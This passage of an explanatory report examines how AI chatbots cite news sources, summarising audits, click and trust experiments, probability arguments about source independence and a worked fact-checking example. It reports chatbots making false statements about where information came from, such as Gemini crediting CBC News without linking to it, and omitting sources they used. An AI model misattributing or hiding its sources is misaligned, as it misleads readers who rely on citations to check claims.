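The second result depends on how the researcher treats links 5 and 6, since each supports only half of sentence 5. If a link has to support the whole sentence by itself, only links 1 and 2 count, and the share of supporting links falls to 33%. The share of sentences supported stays at 60%, because links 5 and 6 together still cover sentence 5.

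A chatbot can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it kept only link 1, all of its citations would support their sentences, but only 20% of its sentences would have support. If it attached all six links to every sentence, 60% of the sentences would still have support, but only 4 of the 30 citations, or 13%, would support the sentence they were attached to, assuming no page also supported another sentence.

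Researchers also have to decide whether to count links that appear only in a list of sources. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. If the three pages supported the sentences that cited them and the other six didn't support the answer, 100% of the links in the text would count as supporting, but only 33% of the whole list would.

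Neither measure tests whether the answer is true. Copilot's sentence about the Oxford vaccine trial would count as supported if the researcher checked only whether the 2006 article mentioned a trial.

### How often broadcasters found faulty sourcing

The EBU and BBC study reports faults per answer instead of per sentence. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. They reviewed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant fault in 45% of them. Significant sourcing faults were the most common type, appearing in 31% of answers. This category covers unsupported claims, answers without sources, and false statements about where information came from.

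Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing faults. It had such faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%.

Part of Gemini's result may come from how the broadcasters worded their questions. They asked the chatbots to favour their own material, with instructions such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Its answer about fires in Los Angeles repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. The journalists found incorrect or unverifiable statements about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other chatbot's. People who don't ask for a particular outlet would probably see this fault less often. The wording doesn't so easily explain why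 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging how AI companies treated the broadcasters' work and were campaigning for more control over its use. They were also well placed to notice when a chatbot had altered a quotation from one of their articles. They published many of the faulty answers, including the links in them, so outsiders can check at least some of the judgements.

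The BBC's own results improved between its first test, which used answers from December 2024, and its second, about six months later. The share of answers with any significant fault fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant sourcing faults fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one. The two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, and their methods differed slightly. The first also used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the improvement.

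No 2026 repeat has been found. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gave the October 2025 figures. Other tests suggest that missing links have become less common. In the February 2026 test based on BBC articles, most answers from Google's newer models had at least one link, although those answers may have come through a different interface. Xu and colleagues still found unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews.

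### Sources used without credit

A chatbot can also leave out sources that it used. Strauss and colleagues measured this with the "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages a system visited minus the number it cited. If a chatbot opens ten relevant pages and cites four, the gap is six.

Their answers came from LMArena, which runs the website that also supplied Yang's data. To compare providers fairly, they estimated the gap for a typical current affairs question with five pages found. They multiplied the probability of any gap by its average size when there was one:

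| Provider | Probability of a gap | Expected number of uncited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 99.3% | 3.12 |
| Google | 70.3% | 3.04 |
| OpenAI | 10.5% | 0.18 |

Perplexity's median gap was five pages, larger than the table suggests, because it typically visited about ten pages instead of five. OpenAI's figure is probably too low because the company appears to trim its logs.

Google's figure is also doubtful. Strauss and colleagues found no citations in 92% of Gemini's answers, but Yang counted an average of 4.7 links per answer for Google's models on the same website. The likely reason is that Strauss and colleagues counted only links in the answer's text, while Google's developer interface supplies source addresses separately. If so, much of Gemini's apparent gap consists of pages it credited outside the text.

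The researchers also assumed that all three providers' systems had used every page in their logs, but an uncited page may have contributed nothing that deserved credit.

The comparison between models is more informative. Two models answered each question, so the researchers could estimate how many more citations a model gave for each extra page it visited. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, or about two to four and a half more citations for every ten extra pages. The estimates for Perplexity's own models covered almost this whole range, so how many sources an answer cites depends heavily on how the company sets up the product.

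In one of two tests of how models credit Canadian journalism, Bridgman and Owen asked four models about 2,267 news stories with web search switched off. For stories from the period covered by a model's training, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge of the events, and 92% of those answers gave no source. The models had no retrieved pages to cite, so the missing sources aren't a failure of claim support. A model may also have learned about the same event from many documents, without any record of which one supplied a particular fact.

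In the other test, with web search on, the researchers asked the models about 140 articles. Depending on the model, 54% to 81% of answers covered enough of the original reporting that many readers would rarely need to open the article. While 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian site, only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked for the outlet's name, the models gave one in 74% to 97% of answers, so they could usually have named an outlet without being asked.

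Models working from memory gave no source in 92% of their knowledgeable answers, while models that could search named a Canadian outlet in 28% of their answers. These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be treated as a before-and-after comparison.

### Correct links that didn't shape the answer

A link can pass all four checks even if the cited page had no effect on the answer. For example, one of the broadcasters' questions was where Elon Musk is from. The answer probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model would give South Africa whichever pages the search returned. Linking that answer to a Reuters profile would still give the reader a correct and useful citation.

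The test without web search suggests that this could happen often with older news, since the models already had some information about most of the stories. It is much less likely for events after a model's training ended, because the facts must then come from a retrieved page or the user's question, though not necessarily from the page the chatbot cites.

To measure a source's influence on an answer, a researcher has to change the source and see whether the answer changes. If an article reports that turnout fell by 2%, for example, the researcher could change the figure to 5%, give the model the edited copy, and ask the same question several times. If the answer changes to 5%, the model is relying on the article. If it stays at 2%, the figure must come from memory or another page. As with hiding outlets' names, outsiders can do this only with a system they build themselves.

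Citation counts in an audit don't measure how much each source influenced the answers. Suppose a chatbot cites Reuters in 40 of 100 answers. When researchers remove the Reuters pages and repeat the questions, the substance changes in only 10 of those answers. Removing pages from another outlet, which the chatbot never cited, changes 15 answers. Reuters is more important to readers who want to check a claim, even though the uncited outlet had more influence on what the chatbot wrote.

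Researchers can therefore use link counts to study which publishers readers can find through a chatbot, but not to measure how much each publisher shaped the text. If 40% of a chatbot's news links go to left-leaning outlets, those outlets may have shaped much more or much less than 40% of what it wrote.

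## What readers do with the listed sources

Citation bias can mislead both people who never look at citations and people who study every one, though in different ways. Some readers take the answer and ignore the links, others glance at the outlets' names, and a few open and read the cited pages. The same person may do all three in a day, depending on how much each question matters.

The choice of sources affects readers who ignore the links only if it shaped the text. If ChatGPT bases its answer about voter ID laws on three pages by opponents of the laws, the answer will probably concentrate on voters who lack identification and say little about fraud. These readers will absorb that emphasis without knowing where it came from. If the model wrote the answer from memory and added the links afterwards, the outlets' politics don't affect these readers, though the presence of links may still make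 the answer seem well researched.

Readers who glance at the source names use them to judge the answer quickly. They may accept an answer because Reuters appears under it, or because they take the Kalamazoo Beacon for a local newspaper. A list of left-leaning outlets could reassure a liberal and put off a conservative, even if both see the same correct answer.

People who read the cited pages are the most likely to notice an unsupported claim. They are also the most affected by which pages the chatbot chose, because they use those pages as evidence.

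### How often people open the links

The best records come from people who let researchers log their browsing. In July 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reported on 900 American adults who made 68,879 different Google searches that March. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the AI Overview in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

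The true figure for cited sources is probably somewhat higher than 1%. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three links in each AI Overview, although most cited at least three. They also reran the searches in April to see which produced an AI Overview, so they must have misclassified some pages. Google called the method flawed and said the searches were not representative, according to PPC Land. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact number, but the true rate would be 10% only if the researchers had missed nine clicks for every one they recorded.

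Whether people click on search results may depend on how they phrase the search. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data, adjusting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. For searches of one or two keywords, the odds of clicking on an ordinary result were about half as high when an AI Overview was present. For a question such as "How do voter ID laws affect turnout?", their estimates imply that the odds were only about a quarter lower. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that people who ask full questions may be more willing to look further.

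These data were observational, so AI Overviews might have appeared mostly on searches that people would have abandoned anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ruled this out with an experiment in January and February 2026. They recruited 1,065 American Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their searches. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's AI Mode.

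On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people from whom it was hidden. Searches ended without an outside click 72% of the time with the AI Overview and 54% of the time without it. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the AI Overview caused the difference. The effect came entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page. A later account of the experiment in ProMarket gives the fall in clicks as 39.8%, rather than the paper's 38%.

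The count covered clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, so clicks on the AI Overview's own links didn't make up for the loss. The loss matters for fact-checking because ordinary results offer a second selection of sources, made by a different process, and someone who stops at the AI Overview doesn't see it. More than 95% of participants in the two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one, and those without AI Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

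Roughly four in ten people who use chatbots for news must click through to the original source always or often, judging by survey figures from 27 countries and territories. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine, but only 9% used chatbots for news at all. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* sets the 4% beside a figure for active users, which makes it look as though almost none of them click.

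The figures of four in ten users and 1% of visits are compatible because survey respondents described their usual habits with news, while the browsing data counted every search, including those for a shop's opening hours. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. Neither figure measures how often someone who doubts a particular claim opens the source for it. The survey suggests that doubt is a common reason for clicking, since chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they clicked to verify the news or learn about the source. But a third of those who used chatbots for news had also asked a chatbot whether a source was reliable, leaving that judgement to the same kind of system that may have chosen the source.

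Ouyang and Narechania ran the only one of these studies that watched people use several chatbots. They asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. Even on ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They still usually rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5, and they were satisfied even with Qwen's answers, although its references had scored lowest for accuracy. Twelve students are too few to rank nine products. These students had been asked to judge accuracy, so people without that instruction would probably check even less.

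### Whether links make people trust an answer

Links could affect how much people believe an answer even if most people don't open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each participant typed ten questions of their own, received answers of up to three sentences from GPT-4, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no links, one link or five links. Some of those with links got pages from a Google search for the answer's text, and others got random pages found for earlier participants' questions.

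Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so having any link seems to have mattered more than having several. Even the relevant links were not used to write the answers, because the system searched for them only after GPT-4 had finished writing.

The paper's best-known finding is that even random links raised trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, links added 0.39 points to trust ratings and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.34. The true interval must be wider, because each person rated ten answers and those ratings aren't independent. Random links may therefore have raised trust slightly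 or not at all. The experiment shows more clearly that people didn't trust answers with random links much less than answers with no links.

Few participants looked closely enough to notice. They checked the links on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and a "check" meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. The experiment therefore measured how many people glanced at the sources, but not how many would have read them.

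Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose links they had checked. This doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Ding and colleagues expected this, as they treat checking as a sign of distrust. When people had checked random links, the answers averaged 7.55, which was statistically no different from answers without links. Checking may therefore have removed any trust the links had added. Yet people who had looked at a random link trusted the next answers as much as before, which suggests that they treated the bad link as an isolated fault.

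Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, most about public policy, such as whether gun control reduces crime. One randomly chosen group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw the same answers with links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on scales from 1 to 7.

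Links raised the average trust rating by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer by 0.12. The effect on trust is small, equivalent to about one reader in eleven raising their rating by one point. It was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and larger for people without a college degree than for those with one. The increase in trust was statistically significant for the questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for those on gun control, immigration, health care, taxes, vaccines or climate change. Each question had much less data than the whole experiment, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects on individual questions. Even so, the results don't suggest that links strongly affect what people believe about the most divisive subjects.

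Li and Aral also replaced one link with a faulty one in some of the answers. Trust fell by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.01, so any effect was tiny. But most of the faulty links were broken. Links that opened an irrelevant page are closer to the faults that a fact-checker needs to notice, and for those the interval, from about −0.14 to 0.12, is too wide to show whether readers reacted. Participants spent about six seconds longer on an answer when it had links, so most can't have read the linked pages.

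Both experiments varied whether links were present and whether they were relevant or worked, but not which outlets they led to. The results therefore can't show whether a link to Fox News would have raised trust as much as one to the New York Times.

### Whether people prefer certain sources

Votes on pairs of answers come closer to testing this, because real answers cite different outlets. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons from AI Search Arena in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. The analysis used the Bradley–Terry model, which in its simplest form gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as

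$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x_A - x_B)}}$$

where *x* is a feature of each answer, such as the share of its news citations that go to left-leaning outlets, and *β* is how strongly that feature affects the choice. If *β* is zero, the feature doesn't matter and the probability is 50%. Yang found no statistically significant effect for the outlets' political lean or their quality. Users did prefer longer answers.

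Users may not have looked at the sources, which would fit the low rates of clicking. Their preferences could also have cancelled out. If 60% of Democrats chose the answer with more left-leaning sources, 60% of Republicans chose the other, and the two parties had equal numbers of voters, each answer would get 50% of the votes overall. Yang didn't know users' politics, so the analysis couldn't separate the two groups.

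A reaction to conservative outlets would also have been hard to detect in this data, because only about 1% of news citations went to them. Most of the questions weren't political, and the analysis left out ties, where users may have seen no important difference between the answers. The result is good evidence that the sources weren't a major influence on users' choices overall, but weak evidence about how a conservative would react to seeing three liberal newspapers cited in an answer about voter ID.

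### Trust and preference are not accuracy

A person can trust an answer more, or prefer it to another, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and a reader who can't tell which accepts 60% at random. On average, the reader will accept 48 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, or 56 correct verdicts. If adding links makes the reader accept 70%, still at random, the total rises to 62. But if only 30 of the answers are right, the same increase in acceptance lowers the total from 46 to 42.

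More trust therefore helps when most answers are right and does harm when most are wrong. Links would help in both cases only if they made people more willing to accept right answers than wrong ones. Ding and colleagues measured trust, as did Li and Aral, and Yang measured preference, so none of their studies shows whether links improved people's verdicts.

No published experiment appears to have varied the political lean of the cited outlets and measured whether readers judge a claim correctly. The belief that biased citations mislead people who check facts rests on indirect evidence. Researchers have shown that chatbots cite some outlets far more often than others and that few people look beyond the answer, but they have not measured how many wrong verdicts result.

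Researchers could easily design such an experiment by showing everyone the same answer and varying only the list beneath it, with links to left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed outlets that all support the text. They would need true and false claims that favour each party, and a record of each reader's politics so that opposite reactions didn't cancel out. This would measure the effect of the outlets' names. To measure the full effect of source selection, they would also need versions in which the chatbot wrote its answer from each set of pages.

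If each person judged one claim and 70% normally reached the right verdict, an experiment would need about 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%. Li and Aral had about 800 people per group, each of whom rated nine answers, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

### How agreement between sources can mislead a careful reader

A reader who opens every link and finds the claim on every page can still end up too confident. How much several sources strengthen the evidence for a claim depends on how they got their information and how the chatbot chose them, and readers can't see either from the list.

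Probability theory can show the size of the problem. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, or 80% likely to be true. For independent reports, the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3$$

where each *r* is how many times more likely an outlet is to publish the report if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone reads that a county turned away 400 voters who lacked identification, and starts with even odds, or 1 to 1. Imagine that an outlet looking into the claim would confirm it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds by 4.

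If three outlets investigate separately and all confirm the claim, the odds that it is true become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If one outlet investigates and the other two copy its report, the odds are only 4 to 1, because the copies would exist whether or not the claim was true. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate investigations expects to be wrong about once in 65 such cases, but will be wrong once in five.

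Readers can easily mistake copies for agreement between independent sources. A newspaper may print a Reuters report under its own name, and readers could mistake the paired sites in the Kalamazoo Beacon's network for two separate sources.

Some cases lie between full independence and pure copying. Before republishing a story, an editor may call the county and drop the story if the county denies it. If this makes republication 1.5 times as likely for a true story as for a false one, two such copies raise the odds that the story is true from 4:1 for a single report to 9:1. Full independence would raise them to 64:1.

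Selection can weaken the evidence even more than copying does. Suppose ten outlets investigate a claim separately, each with the same 80% chance of confirming it if it is true and 20% if it is false, and the chatbot shows three confirmations whenever at least three exist. A true claim will almost always get at least three, but a false one will still get them about 32% of the time, so seeing three confirmations multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1/0.32, or 3.1. With 20 outlets, a false claim would get at least three confirmations 79% of the time, and seeing three would give the reader almost no evidence that the claim is true.

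In every row of the table, the reader sees the same thing: three pages from three outlets, all of which support the claim.

| How the three pages came about | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate investigations, chosen without regard to their results | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Two separate investigations and one copy | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One investigation and two copies with some checking | 9 to 1 | 90% |
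| One investigation and two plain copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three confirmations picked from ten separate investigations | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| Three confirmations picked from twenty separate investigations | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

The last two rows describe an extreme case, and no study has shown that chatbots search for confirmations in this way. But a milder version could occur without an intention to mislead. A search for "county turned away voters without ID" will favour pages that repeat the claim over a correction with a different headline. A newspaper that investigated and found nothing may not have published a story. Readers can't tell by opening the links that the correction or the newspaper's finding is missing, because the listed pages support the claim.

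Agreement between outlets can be weaker evidence when they share a political lean, even if they don't copy each other and the chatbot doesn't select for a conclusion. For example, outlets that oppose voter ID laws may be less sceptical of a story about voters turned away. Suppose each would publish it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Each report then doubles the odds that the story is true, so three multiply them by 8. An outlet that supports the laws might publish the story only 40% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so its report alone would also multiply the odds by 8. These numbers are invented, but they show why the political lean of the listed sources can matter even to a reader who cares only about the facts. One report from an outlet with a reason to doubt the story can be as strong evidence as three from outlets inclined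 to believe it.

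## How to check a claim when a chatbot has chosen the sources

A list of links doesn't show how many investigations the linked pages rely on or what the list leaves out. A reader can often find out in a few minutes by isolating the claim, finding the relevant passage on each cited page, and checking who runs each site. The reader can then trace the report to its origin, count the independent sources, and search outside the chatbot for evidence that contradicts the claim.

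### A claim about a city budget

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Calder Falls, an invented city, has cut its fire department's budget. The chatbot answers, "Yes. The city council cut the fire department's budget by 12% this year, which has slowed emergency response times." It links to the Calder Falls Gazette, a national news portal, a site called Calder Falls Budget Watch and a budget document on the city's website.

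| Step | What the reader finds | Verdict on the 12% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | Links to four different sites | Looks well supported |
| Isolate the claim | The answer makes two claims, one about the budget and one about response times | Still looks well supported, but response times need a separate check |
| Find the passage | The Gazette and the portal say the mayor *proposed* a 12% cut. The city's document, also a proposal, lists $44 million, down from $50 million. Only Budget Watch says the council made the cut. | One page in four supports it |
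| Identify who runs each site | Budget Watch belongs to a council candidate's campaign | Only an interested party supports it |
| Trace the report | The Gazette and the portal carry the same news agency report, which took its figure from the city's document. Budget Watch links to that report. | No page has evidence of a council vote |
| Count independent sources | One for the proposal, none for the vote | Unproven |
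| Search outside the chatbot | Council minutes show that members restored $5 million before approving the budget, so the department gets $49 million | False: the council cut the budget by 2% |

A reader doesn't have to complete every step. Anyone who notices that the city's document is only a proposal can go straight to the adopted budget.

Writing a claim as one sentence that names who did what, by how much and when helps to isolate it. For example, "The council cut the budget by 12% this year" needs evidence of a council decision, which is easy to overlook when the claim is worded as "the 12% budget cut".

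The quickest way to find the passage is to search the page for the figure and read the paragraphs around it. In the experiments reported in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people judged news more accurately when they could read the full article instead of only the headline and opening, and when they knew its source.

Some readers stop once they have compared the answer with its sources. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed and interviewed 30 adults who used Google and Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in summer 2023. With the chatbot, participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources correctly, but not whether independent sources agreed. They also relied on recognising the sources' names. In the Calder Falls case, a reader with these habits would find the word "proposed" but miss the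 council's later decision.

Copied news agency reports often credit the agency at the top or bottom. If there is no credit, searching for an unusual sentence in quotation marks may bring up other copies. The number of independent sources matters most when readers can't inspect the original evidence, as with an anonymous official's account. But a council's minutes record its decision directly, so another newspaper report about the vote would add little.

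### Evidence for lateral reading

Lateral reading means judging a website by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Stanford News (2017) reported that the fact-checkers were the fastest and most accurate. They left an unfamiliar site almost at once and read it closely only after looking elsewhere, according to an article about the research in the education magazine Kappan. The historians and students stayed on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them.

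With only ten fact-checkers, the study can't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of their experience. A fact-checker who leaves a site to search for information about it already knows many of the outlets that come up, while a beginner may not.

In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) tested whether a short tip would help ordinary readers judge scientific claims. They showed 5,387 people in Britain a Facebook post about science and asked whether its claims were valid. Some participants first saw a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and looking past the first search results. Others could double their fee by answering correctly. The table shows how many judged the post correctly.

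| Group | Experiment 1: familiar and unfamiliar sources | Experiment 2: unfamiliar sources only |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 78.2% | 64.6% |
| Pop-up | 78.1% | 66.2% |
| Payment for accuracy | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| Both | not tested | 72.9% |

The pop-up alone had no detectable effect on these percentages, although it slightly improved a finer measure of accuracy in the second experiment. Few people followed its advice. In the first experiment, 20% of those who saw the pop-up used both techniques when they didn't know the source, and 6.7% did when they trusted the source. The pop-up raised use by at most 13.5 percentage points. Even if the techniques improved each extra user's chance of being right by 10 points, the average would rise by only about 1.4 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a brief tip seldom changes behavior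 than that lateral reading doesn't work.

Teaching people to check claims has had mixed results. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites earlier research in which school and college students improved after learning fact-checkers' strategies in person. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) followed 459 Swedish students, some of whom had taken a single fact-checking workshop. Three months later, the workshop group was not significantly better at judging news and didn't report using verification tools more often. The skill probably needs regular practice.

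### When searching backfires

Searching can also make people more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with American participants. In the first, people judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and six professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding. That group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

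The effect was similar when people judged the articles three to six months after publication. In another experiment, participants judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had first called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had first called it true changed their answer to false.

The last experiment recorded what people typed into Google and what they found. At least one unreliable site appeared in the results for 77% of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address, compared with 21% of other searches. One article predicted an "engineered famine". Searches about it that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, but those that mentioned "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had written about famine but were unlikely to use the article's phrase.

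Searching didn't increase belief in false articles among people whose first ten results all came from highly reliable sites. This fits the idea that unreliable results increase that belief, but doesn't prove it, because people who get better results may also be more careful readers.

Searching increased belief in both true and false articles. In the last experiment, belief rose by 15 percentage points for true articles and 10.7 for false ones. In the experiment where people judged each article twice, it rose by 2.1 points for true articles and 7.1 for false ones. Whether searching helps overall therefore depends partly on how much of what people check is false.

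Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed 765 of the recorded searches, all about misleading articles. People who recognised an article as false had made slightly more searches on average (1.8 against 1.5) and borrowed fewer words from its headline. But people who already doubted the article may have been more likely to use their own words, so this comparison can't show that better searches led to better judgements. In a separate simulation, a language model wrote the queries, so readers' beliefs couldn't influence them. When the model reworded weak first queries using information from the whole results page, the results still improved.

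Searching for "council cut fire budget 12%" will favour pages that repeat the Calder Falls claim, so someone checking it should avoid that wording. A search for "Calder Falls adopted budget fire department" could bring up a document that proves the claim wrong. Using a search engine outside the chatbot can also turn up sites that chatbots don't cite, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison showed.

Searching can backfire, but in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it. They had already given the videos low ratings, and there was plenty of reliable material on COVID-19 to find.

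Using a chatbot instead of a search engine may reduce the risk of coming to believe a false story. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford of New York University describes a follow-up to research by Aslett and colleagues. The follow-up compared Google with Perplexity and found that both increased belief in false stories where reliable sources were scarce, but Perplexity did so much less. The interview gives no figures for the difference.

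### How well chatbots check political claims

Readers can also ask a chatbot to search and reach a verdict for them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, from November 2025, tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information. For each label, the researchers calculated

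$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is how often PolitiFact agreed when the model used a label, and recall is the share of claims given that label by PolitiFact that the model labeled the same way. The average across the six labels gives a score from 0 to 1.

The researchers also gave each model summaries of the six PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim.

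| Model | No help | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The summaries improved scores by 233% on average across the tests, but they included PolitiFact's verdicts. The correct article was among the six summaries 98% of the time, so a model could do well by copying its verdict. The gain is good evidence that models can use a professional fact-check, but weak evidence that they can judge a claim from sources that don't give a verdict.

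Web search gave the GPT models some of the same help, because about half of their answers linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim. With web search, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave links in only 14 answers, which may explain why searching didn't improve its score. A chatbot's verdict and the PolitiFact article it cites count as one source.

The models in the PolitiFact test date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The closest recent results, from NPR's test of foreign propaganda and Forum AI's test of news answers, are for other tasks. Repeating the PolitiFact test would require new claims, because the old verdicts may be in newer models' training data. NPR reports research showing that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

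### Asking a second chatbot

A second chatbot is most useful for finding other pages. Its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it appears, because both may be repeating the same error.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 56.25% of the time and both wrong 6.25% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence, and they will still be right 75% of the time. If half of each chatbot's mistakes come from a cause that makes both wrong, and the rest are independent, they will be right about 82% of the time when they agree.

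Two models from the same company are a poor check on each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the same ten most-cited sources in the PolitiFact test, and Yang found similar overlap among models from each provider. Chatbots from different companies tend to cite different pages. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found differences in the sources that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat selected. But a second chatbot could cite two other newspapers that printed the same agency report about Calder Falls. Even without a web search, models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake.

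A search engine that agrees with a chatbot may be relying on the same source. Rutherford says that many people who used Perplexity in the follow-up study checked its answers with Google and felt comfortable moving on if they matched. If Perplexity and Google had both found the same false report, this check would have made people more confident without giving them more evidence.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources usually produces a better second response. He has also found chatbots useful for locating sources in other languages, once when the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish. But the reader still has to open those sources because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, the same assistant may make a claim, name its authority and describe the supporting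 evidence. In Calder Falls, a better request would be for the record of the council's final vote.

Regular help from a chatbot may also make people less alert. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points while they discussed news items with an AI. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items right after a session had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fake content. Their unaided accuracy before sessions hadn't changed significantly, so the decline may reflect a temporary drop in vigilance rather than a lasting loss of skill.

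### When to stop

A reader can stop checking once a record settles the exact claim. In Calder Falls, that record is the adopted budget together with the minutes of the vote, provided the council hasn't amended the budget since. More news reports about the proposal wouldn't change the verdict.

Readers can also reasonably stop when reworded searches keep returning copies of the same report, or when the last page they can trace the claim to doesn't say where its information came from. The claim is then unverified, which doesn't mean it is false. If the decision matters, the reader can ask the city clerk for the document. For major breaking news, Rutherford recommends waiting an hour or two for reliable outlets to cover the story.

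More checking doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found no evidence that people who verified answers more extensively were more likely to be right, particularly on difficult tasks. One search for a record that could contradict the claim is more useful than several that repeat the chatbot's wording. For the claim about response times, for example, a reader would search for the fire department's records from before and after the new budget took effect.

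## Changing which sources are cited and how they are shown

Few people will look up council minutes every time a chatbot gives them a figure. Companies could spare readers some of this work by limiting the pages a chatbot searches, changing how the model chooses among them, or showing more about each source. Researchers have tested examples of all three, though mostly on subjects other than news.

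### Searching a vetted collection instead of the open web

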